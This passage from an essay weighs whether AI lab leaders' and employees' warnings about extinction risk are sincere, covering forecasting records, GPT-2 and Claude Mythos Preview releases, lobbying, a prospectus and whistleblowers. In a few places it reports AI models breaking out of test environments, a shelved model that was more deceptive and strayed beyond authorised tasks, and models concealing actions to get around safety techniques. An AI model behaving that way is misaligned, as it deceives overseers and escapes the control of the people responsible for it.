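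It also makes sense that company leaders would forecast well over short periods, because they have seen the next model, know how much computing power they have ordered, and decide what their staff work on. These advantages help little in forecasting 2040. The ordinary researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey had none of them, and their mathematics forecast suggests that building AI does not by itself make someone a good judge of where it is going.

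### What society does with AI

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at reading scans within five years. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative website Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt also argues that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

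Hinton was right that AI would get very good at recognising patterns in images. But inventing better neural networks had taught him little about the rest of radiologists' work or what affects demand for it. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and cheaper scans can increase the demand for people to deal with them.

Todd notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Its abilities grew faster than nearly all of them expected. Anyone who had foreseen the test scores and assumed that the economy would change to match would have been wrong about the economy.

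Any forecast of extinction depends partly on whether governments act, whether companies slow down when they see a problem, and how much control people hand over to machines. Political scientists and historians may be better able than engineers to answer many of these questions. But a lab employee who has watched managers weigh a safety test against a launch date knows something about how AI companies behave under pressure that few outsiders can learn.

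### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound basis for putting a number on the risk of extinction from AI. No past event resembles extinction caused by AI, so forecasters can't estimate the risk from past cases, as an insurer does with the records of many similar drivers. They also have no well-supported theory of how AI and society will develop, like the theories physicists use to calculate some risks. They are left with personal judgement, and stating it as a percentage makes it seem more precise than it is.

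A good record on other questions doesn't show that the number is reliable, because forecasters can be accurate about ordinary events and badly wrong about very rare ones. Nobody could score the tournament's forecasts about AI if humanity died out, and survival would provide little evidence about which forecasts were better. The median expert put the chance that humanity survives AI until 2100 at 97% and the median superforecaster put it at 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

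The best reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some estimate. A government that does nothing about a danger is treating it as unlikely enough to ignore, whether or not anyone writes down a figure. Numbers at least show how far people disagree. Two officials could both call extinction "a real possibility" without discovering that one means one chance in three and the other one in a thousand. The objection also applies to low estimates. If nobody can estimate the risk, the superforecasters' 0.38% is as baseless as the experts' 3%, and so is Yann LeCun's confidence that it is effectively zero.

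Narayanan and Kapoor could accept some of this, since they want policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible. But they also argue that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Their objection is right about anyone who treats a 3% median as a measurement. It does not show that the danger is small, or that people should stop stating their beliefs as probabilities. A builder's p(doom) is best read as a report of how worried that person is, and the evidence for the danger has to come from the builder's reasons.

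### From capability to catastrophe

Rutger Bregman's case for listening to the worried forecasters is that they were right about AI's progress. How much that should count depends on why a listener doubted them. Put simply:

probability of catastrophe = probability that AI becomes powerful enough × probability of catastrophe if it does

The forecasting record bears almost entirely on how powerful AI will become. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener sees a 50% chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it causes one if it does. The overall risk is then 5%. If the record persuades this listener to raise the 50% to 90%, the overall risk rises only to 9%, and even certainty would raise it only to 10%. Another listener thinks AI will probably stall and sees a 2% chance of it becoming that powerful, so with the same 10% the overall risk is 0.2%.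 Raising the 2% to 90% would bring this listener's estimate to 9% as well, 45 times what it was.

People who dismissed the danger because they thought AI would never become very capable should have changed their minds considerably, given its recent progress. People who expected powerful AI but thought engineers would keep it under control have much less reason to. LeCun has made both kinds of argument, and the progress has weakened only his claim that language models are a dead end.

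Evidence about control has to come from elsewhere, such as how present systems behave and how good their safeguards are. That evidence is mixed. The break-ins during Anthropic's tests were not catastrophic, but the company took months to find one of them, and METR's reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. METR judged the risk to be low mainly because of what the models could not yet do, but most forecasters have underestimated how quickly such limits disappear.

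## Whether company leaders gain from warning

A company that warns about its own product would normally expect to lose customers. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy report saying it fears that F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames but can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. The heads of several frontier labs have talked about AI in much this way. Newport calls the practice "doom trolling" and suspects it serves the labs' shareholders.

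If Newport is right, the leaders' warnings don't go against their own interests, so the third premise of the builders' argument doesn't hold for these leaders. Critics have proposed four ways a leader could gain from warning, and each implies different conduct.

### Four possible gains

A warning about AI can also advertise it. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype", which *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) defines as criticism that depends on and adds to the hype around a technology. Vinsel was mainly criticizing academics and journalists, but Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to people with something to sell. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that people who promise superintelligence and people who dread it both help convince the public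 that AI is far more powerful than it is.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a story that OpenAI voluntarily published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. In OpenAI's account, the model persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The company left out the prompts and human help that had made this possible. Quanta Magazine suggests that such stories are better advertising than any a company could buy. If this is why leaders warn about AI, their warnings should be most common when they need investors and customers, and should come from companies across the industry.

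Warnings could also lead to rules that hurt smaller rivals. Economists call it regulatory capture when rules come to benefit the firms they are meant to restrain. A safety test or a licence costs a small company about as much as a large one, so a requirement that a large company can easily afford may keep a start-up out of the market. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun has made the same charge against the industry's leaders for years. If this is their motive, leaders should be asking for licences, expensive tests and limits on open models, which anyone can download and run, and resisting rules that apply only to the largest firms.

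The law professor Ryan Calo suggested a third gain in Undark in 2023, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. Today's AI makes errors, reproduces bias, helps governments and companies watch people, and uses a lot of energy. Fixing these problems is expensive, while drawing attention to extinction costs a company little. Calo expected the response to such warnings to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers, and donations to sympathetic laboratories. If he was right, people who hear about extinction would worry less about present harms, and companies would fight rules on those harms while welcoming talk of distant ones.

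The last gain goes to whoever appears most trustworthy with AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) summarises the message to regulators as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you". Sam Altman, who had faced this accusation himself, made it against Anthropic in April 2026. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell the people below a shelter for $100 million. A leader with this motive would be expected to warn more than rivals do, contrast the company's safeguards with rivals' carelessness, and charge for protection.

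The four accounts partly conflict, since any AI company can use fear to advertise its power, but only a few can pose as the careful one. A critic who switches between the accounts can explain anything a company does, so each account should be tested separately on its own predictions.

### Chiefs who play the risk down

In Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, written in December 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a very large technology company who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. The other leaders would have had good reason to frighten people about AI if doing so helped sell it. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped", and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the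 chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven.

In 2014, according to a book that Obsolete cites, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting, hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg was afraid that lawmakers would think companies like Facebook were about to harm the world. He evidently expected the warnings to hurt his company more than they helped it.

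This comparison weakens the claim that these warnings are advertising, but less than Lovely implies. Microsoft and Amazon had profitable businesses to protect in 2014 and 2024. A start-up with few customers has to persuade people of what its technology could become, and may gain from making the technology's future effects sound enormous, even if they also sound frightening.

The start-ups' own behaviour is more telling, because their leaders emphasised hope just when their companies needed a great deal of money, the reverse of what the advertising account predicts. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI mentions changes in the labour market but not extinction. The following month OpenAI announced that it had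 raised $6.6 billion, one of the largest private investments in any company up to that time. Also in October, Dario Amodei published a long essay about AI's benefits, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely attributes the two men's change in emphasis to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allows that their views may really have shifted.

The warnings grew louder again in 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said in September that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the whole internet. Six weeks later, Anthropic published the document offering its shares to the public. The timing might suggest a sales campaign, but a sincere leader would also have had reason to speak up then, because AI models had already broken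 out of test environments and into other companies' systems.

Lovely thinks the founders' statements from a decade ago are probably closest to what they believe. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) makes a similar argument about Musk, who gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before critics began calling his warnings a sales technique. These early statements make it unlikely that the men invented the fear to sell a product, though they could still have exaggerated it later.

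### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back in 2019

The charge that AI companies frighten people for publicity goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version of the model. It was worried that people would use the full version to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, but it did not give extinction as a reason.

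OpenAI then released the model in stages. The first version was only 8% of the size of the full one, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model came out in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that by then researchers at Cornell University had asked readers to rate how credible the model's text was. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version half its size. Another group showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

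One explanation of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 in February 2019 is that it was advertising, and that a little-known lab won headlines around the world by calling its product too dangerous to release. OpenAI had a motive, since it set up a profit-making arm that March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July. But several things it wrote in February would have made poor advertising. It said it was not sure that withholding the model was right, called the decision an experiment, promised to discuss it again in six months, and pointed out that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that Hugging Face also decided not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2, and that a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute withheld the large versions of its own text generator.

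OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 looks excessive in hindsight, at least for the months in which anyone measured misuse. But the company checked whether its fears were coming true, reported that they had not, and released the model. A company that only wanted publicity would have had less reason to report this or release the model. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, two of the people who wrote the February announcement, later helped found Anthropic, which made a similar decision about a far more capable model seven years after that announcement.

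### Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in 2026

On April 7, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and the company wanted to give defenders time to fix them. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Google, and charged them $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they put into the model and $125 per million it produced.

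Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing". He said some people use safety as a reason to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that OpenAI would lean towards wider releases. As head of Anthropic's closest rival, he had an interest in saying so. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* reports that LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could achieve similar results. In *The AI Mythos* (2026), the media critic Naureckas endorses a magazine writer's view that the industry has used the claim "too dangerous to release" before.

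People outside the company could check part of Anthropic's claim. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models' hacking ability since 2023 and had no product to sell. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, with a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. The Decoder reports that the simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no security software, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected target. The institute did conclude that, once inside, the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself.

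The independent developer Simon Willison wrote that the security risks "really are credible" and that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off, even though the decision shut him out. The danger was therefore at least partly real, but Altman could still be right that announcing it was good marketing.

The arrangement fits the safe-hands account better than the advertising one. Anthropic described a danger that its own product had created or revealed, offered the product as the remedy, and charged for it. It also temporarily gave up sales to everyone else. Later in the year it released Claude Mythos 5 along with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards. In October it gave security professionals wider access to its strongest models.

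One safeguard in that later release came close to what the capture account predicts. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic had limited how much the model would help with AI research, without telling users when this happened. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the secrecy "shockingly hostile". Anthropic presumably feared that AI would speed up AI research, but the limit also hampered possible competitors. After the criticism, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that the model either refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and tells the user in both cases.

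### What the companies lobbied for

The best evidence for the capture account comes from May 2023. Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models, which would have required any newcomer to get permission to compete with OpenAI. That same month, as Calo noted in Undark, he said OpenAI might leave Europe if the European Union's rules proved too burdensome. By May 2025 he had changed his mind about US regulation, and told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

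In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes, but only for models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill exempted most small rivals, so it offered large companies little protection from competition and placed nearly all the burden on them. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Anthropic at first refused to support it and asked for changes, including one that would stop the state from suing a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

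These positions count against the idea that the industry as a whole spreads fear to get regulated. They are compatible with the narrower charge that companies welcome rules on others and resist rules on themselves. A reader's comment on Lovely's article quotes research that found two organisations close to Microsoft lobbying in different directions. Each asked for what suited its own business: GitHub, which Microsoft owns and which depends on freely shared software, wanted to exempt open models from regulation, while OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, wanted restrictions on models above a certain size.

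Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed more about AI regulation after 2024. In 2025 Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Ted Cruz championed, and endorsed a California law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Marc Andreessen's investment firm funded a political group that opposes state-by-state regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that supports AI safeguards. In April 2026 Fortune called Illinois the two companies' latest battleground, as the state considered who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI.

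Sacks could reply that the Californian law asked for things Anthropic was already doing, so complying was easy for the company and some trouble for its rivals. That objection is fair, but it supports the safe-hands account as much as his own. Anthropic's position on open models supports his case better. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined dozens of others in signing a letter on open models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that this left Anthropic alone in defending the business model all three companies depend on, selling access to models that nobody can download. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for banning open models and that less capable ones were "a public good". But he wanted tighter controls on dangerous capabilities and on the export of advanced chips, both of which would hold back some of his competitors.

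A policy can be in a company's interest and also be right. Someone who sincerely believed powerful AI was dangerous would want to limit who can download it, but so would someone who wanted to sell it without competition. Anthropic's support for these controls is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Its qualified support for a law that would have mainly burdened Anthropic and its largest rivals is somewhat stronger evidence.

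### Whether fear distracts people from present harms

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested Calo's suspicion in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, described in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. People were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. The headlines about catastrophic risk made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about the harms AI does now.

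*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from different evidence, finding that attention to AI's immediate problems had not declined as talk of extinction spread, and in some cases had grown. But Calo's argument was also about money and governments' attention, which are more limited than worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. A minister who spends a week preparing for a summit on catastrophic AI has one less week to work on facial recognition, even if voters care about both.

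### A shelved model and a proposed limit

A company gives up more by cancelling a product than by issuing a warning. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

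By shelving the model, OpenAI presumably lost some sales and fell behind its competitors for a few weeks before it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But business customers don't want a model that lies about its work or does things nobody asked for, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might have shelved it too. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes its own tests seriously than that its leaders expect AI to kill people.

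Altman and Brockman made a broader proposal on November 30, which The Next Web reported. They wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to move each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

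perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words. Lower perplexity is better. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it reported a perplexity of 8.6 on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, compared with a previous record of 99 and an estimated 1 to 2 for people.

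Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Labs also improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. This can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity would push labs towards reinforcement learning, and a model could become more dangerous while staying within the limit.

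The leading labs would lose much of their advantage under a limit that worked, because they would have to stop at it while others caught up. A leader who was only advertising has little reason to want one. So far, though, neither company has given up much, since the limits depend on an agreement that does not exist. A critic could also suspect that Altman and Brockman prefer a bargain among companies to a law, and Brockman's political donations make that suspicion reasonable. Kaplan's reply was riskier than a statement of principle, because competitors could learn something about Anthropic's models from the figures he published.

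### The risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Ortutay counts 93 pages of "risk factors" out of 335, or 28%. SpaceX, which went public in June, gave them 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%.

The sentence in Anthropic's SEC filing that attracted most attention was more guarded than the headlines about it. Anthropic wrote that people inside the company and elsewhere had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers failed to take appropriate precautions. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence in full. Anthropic reported the concern but did not say how likely it considered the outcome. Amodei has put his own estimate at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human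 extinction* (2026).

Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or the training of later models. It said the models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they were doing, so its ability to measure their alignment might decline. It also said that no single insurer could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either.

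The State of AI argues that such statements deserve more weight than Anthropic's earlier ones because executives are legally accountable for a prospectus. On this view, the company's talk of extinction had for years carried no penalty and set it apart as the careful lab. But the law deters false reassurance much more than excessive warning. Buyers can sue a company whose prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact, while a company that lists a danger which never arrives will almost never be sued for it. Its lawyers therefore have every reason to include anything that might matter.

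Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to mention extinction in the prospectus. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger had talked about it publicly only weeks before, and leaving it out would have exposed the company to a lawsuit after any serious accident. Journalists had expected the disclosure. In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published on September 10, Semafor listed joke risk factors, beginning with the collapse of civilisation, and wondered how the lawyers would word the real ones.

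The disclosure is weak evidence of either sincerity or marketing, because Anthropic would have had to make it whether or not its leaders believed in the danger. If the probability of including the sentence was 0.99 when they believed in it and 0.95 when they did not, the likelihood ratio is only 1.04. The founders' letter to investors is better evidence of how Anthropic sells itself, since no law required them to write that the company exists in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers. Ortutay writes that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

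### How investors and customers reacted

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company priced them at $83, above the expected range, for a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, beating SpaceX's record of $75 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, up 34%. They closed at just over $97 on a day when US indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

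A first-day gain of 17% is ordinary, so it doesn't show that fear attracted investors. Since 1980, newly listed American shares have risen by almost a fifth on average on their first day. Anthropic's reputation for caution may even have lowered the price. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested this could lead some investors to value the stock less.

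Investors also can't protect themselves against extinction by selling Anthropic's shares, because cash and government bonds would be just as worthless if AI killed everyone. In the economic model in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), people whose jobs AI might take can partly insure themselves by owning AI shares, which pushes up the price. But those shares would pay most in the futures where AI is powerful enough to be most dangerous, and a payout is worthless after extinction, so the risk of extinction cancels some of the extra value. In this model, a believable warning of extinction therefore makes AI shares somewhat less attractive relative to other shares. For such warnings to work as advertising, their other message, that AI will be enormously powerful, must outweigh this effect.

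Few studies have measured whether company leaders gain from warning about AI. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 by the kind of AI risk they covered and tested whether shares that moved with each kind of news earned different returns. Only the category labelled misinformation had a reliable effect, and its peaks mostly reflected news about AI laws and policy. The study had no usable category for news about AI systems failing or escaping control, so it does not show whether investors reward or punish talk of extinction.

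The clearest market reactions followed news of Claude Mythos Preview. On March 27, after an unsecured data store revealed the model's existence, shares in the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5% (Kumaresan, *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, 2026). On April 9, two days after Anthropic announced that it was holding the model back, an index of American software companies fell 3.1% (Reuters, *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears*, 2026), although the broader market rose that day (CRN, *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*).

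Investors evidently took the announcement as a sign that AI was powerful enough to threaten other companies' products, which fits the advertising account. But shares had already fallen on the leak, before Anthropic had held anything back, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warning from that of the news that such a model existed. Anthropic was not yet listed, and the shares that fell were those of other companies, including some of its customers and partners.

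The effect on customers is even less clear. Ortutay notes that Anthropic courts businesses by stressing how seriously it takes safety, but nobody appears to have measured how many would have gone elsewhere if it had kept quiet. Warnings can also turn the public against the industry. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* argues that this has happened, and that leaders who told people AI might replace them or worse should not be baffled that people believed it. In an August 2026 reply quoted by Willison (2026), Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he instead blamed decades of distrust in companies and governments, along with the industry's failure so far to deliver the benefits it had promised. Neither side offers data to settle this. If Capital Brief is right, the warnings have hurt the industry, and are closer to statements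 against the leaders' own interest than their critics acknowledge.

### What a motive to exaggerate shows

Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products may destroy humanity, they should stop building them and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are spreading anxiety for money. Company leaders usually answer that their rivals would carry on without them. That answer may be self-serving, but the leaders could still believe in the danger, because people often do things they consider dangerous when the rewards are large. Their decision to keep building is therefore relevant to judging their conduct, but it doesn't show what they believe.

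People can have a motive to exaggerate and still be sincere. Calo, who suspected market forces behind the 2023 statement on extinction, thought most of its signers were genuinely concerned. Lovely asked an employee of a leading AI company whether its founders took the risk seriously. The employee, who had discussed it privately with nearly everyone relevant, said it was "usually" quite a genuine concern. One reader of Newport's post pointed out that fossil fuel companies also knew their products were dangerous but went to great lengths to hide it. If warning about a dangerous product were an obvious way to make money, more industries would have tried it.

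A motive matters because it makes a warning more likely even when there is no danger. The builder in the earlier example would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger was real and 0.2 if it was not, so a warning raised a listener's estimate from 10% to 25%. Suppose a company leader would warn with probability 0.66 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it is not (these numbers are also invented). The leader is far more likely than the builder to warn when there is no danger, because the publicity and the reputation for caution are worth having either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.66 divided by 0.55, or 1.2, so the odds of danger rise from 1:9 to 1.2:9 and the listener's estimate rises from 10% to about 12%.

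If a company leader gains from warning about AI, the warning is weak evidence of danger, even if the leader believes it. A second leader's warning would add even less evidence if both leaders had the same incentives and were responding to the same market. An employee who gives up pay or a career to give the same warning does not share those incentives.

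## Employees and scientists who warn at a cost

US courts usually don't let a witness repeat what somebody said outside the courtroom, because nobody can cross-examine the absent speaker. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for statements against interest, such as admitting to a debt. If the speaker is unavailable, the court can hear a remark so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it "only if the person believed it to be true".

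The Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car Reginald Harris was driving, and Harris told an investigator he was delivering it for a man named Williamson. Admitting that he was carrying drugs damaged Harris, but naming Williamson may have helped him by shifting the blame. The Court held that judges must consider each remark separately, because people who lie often mix lies with damaging truths.

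Listeners outside court also trust people who argue against their own interests. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Students read a newspaper interview attributed to either a criminal, Joe "the Shoulder" Napolitano, or a respected public official. The speaker argued for either stricter courts with more power or more lenient ones. When the criminal argued for leniency, he moved opinion slightly the other way. When he argued for stricter courts, he was about as persuasive as the official. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* uses the experiment to illustrate that people trust speakers who seem to have nothing to gain.

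The experiment measured whom people believe, which may differ from whom they should believe. Speakers can also pretend to have nothing to gain, which is easier than faking a real sacrifice. A psychology textbook from Macmillan describes how companies pay writers to pose online as delighted customers and to add typing errors to seem like ordinary people.

In the illustrative example, a warning from a builder who could speak freely raised a listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%. Suppose instead that warning means resigning, as three General Electric nuclear engineers did in 1976, and giving up a lot of money. Many builders who see a real danger will then keep quiet, so the probability of a warning when the danger is real falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Far fewer will make that sacrifice when there is no danger, so the probability in that case falls from 0.2 to 0.02. The likelihood ratio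 is 0.2 divided by 0.02, or 10, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 10:9 and the listener's estimate from 10% to about 53%.

The sacrifice strengthens the warning only because having to make it deters false alarms more than true ones. If it had cut both probabilities by the same factor, the ratio would have stayed at 3. It should discourage people who are bluffing or only half convinced, but it won't discourage people who are sincerely wrong. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. Their sacrifice was good evidence that they believed this, but no evidence that it was true. A sacrifice is therefore a good answer to the charge that builders are selling something, but a much weaker answer to the charge that they picked up a mistaken belief from one another.

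### What people gave up, from 2023 to early 2026

Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had left Google after ten years and that part of him regretted his life's work. He wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. He gave up little in money or career, since he was 75, said he was getting too old for detailed technical work, and had sold his small company to Google in 2013 for $44 million. He mostly sacrificed pride, because he was casting doubt on the value of the research that had made him famous.

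Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, took a much larger financial risk. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and under its exit terms anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million, which he estimated was roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

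The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's earned shares and would release former employees from the promise. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares. But he expected to lose them when he decided to refuse, so keeping them does not count against his sincerity.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same month that Piper's story appeared. He had co-led its team for controlling superintelligence, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a phrase that *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes. He also said that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work, so he gave up relatively little by leaving. His complaint about computing power is useful because he was describing something he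 had managed himself, though the head of any team might make a similar complaint about its budget.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way of reporting dangers to the board and to regulators, to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and much of what worried the signers was legal.

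Six of the letter's thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current lab employee to sign by name, said he had no particular danger to report there. The letter is therefore better evidence that employees were afraid to speak than of what they would have said.

Fear of speaking also makes silence less reassuring. When the builder in the example could speak freely, silence lowered the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 5%. If the builder would lose a job and a fortune by warning, the probability of silence is 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.98 if it is not, so silence lowers the estimate only to about 8%. Before May 2024, anyone reassured by the silence of former OpenAI employees was overlooking what some of them stood to lose by speaking.

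Legal protection for employees who speak out, which the California law that Anthropic endorsed in 2025 gives to some lab staff, will lead more people to report real dangers. It will also make employees' silence stronger evidence that they see no danger. Each warning will be weaker evidence of sincerity, because the employees who give it risk less, but the public still benefits overall because it needs to hear about dangers more than it needs proof that the people warning of them are sincere.

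Mrinank Sharma led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026, when he resigned with an open letter saying that the world was in peril from a set of connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of anything specific, and he told readers less about AI than most people who leave. He also had less to gain than most of them, since he gave up a senior job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups and said he hoped to study poetry.

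### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous amount of text. His work was to make models more capable, although ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher. His pretraining work gave him a close view of how fast models were improving, and less reason than a safety researcher to exaggerate the importance of safety research.

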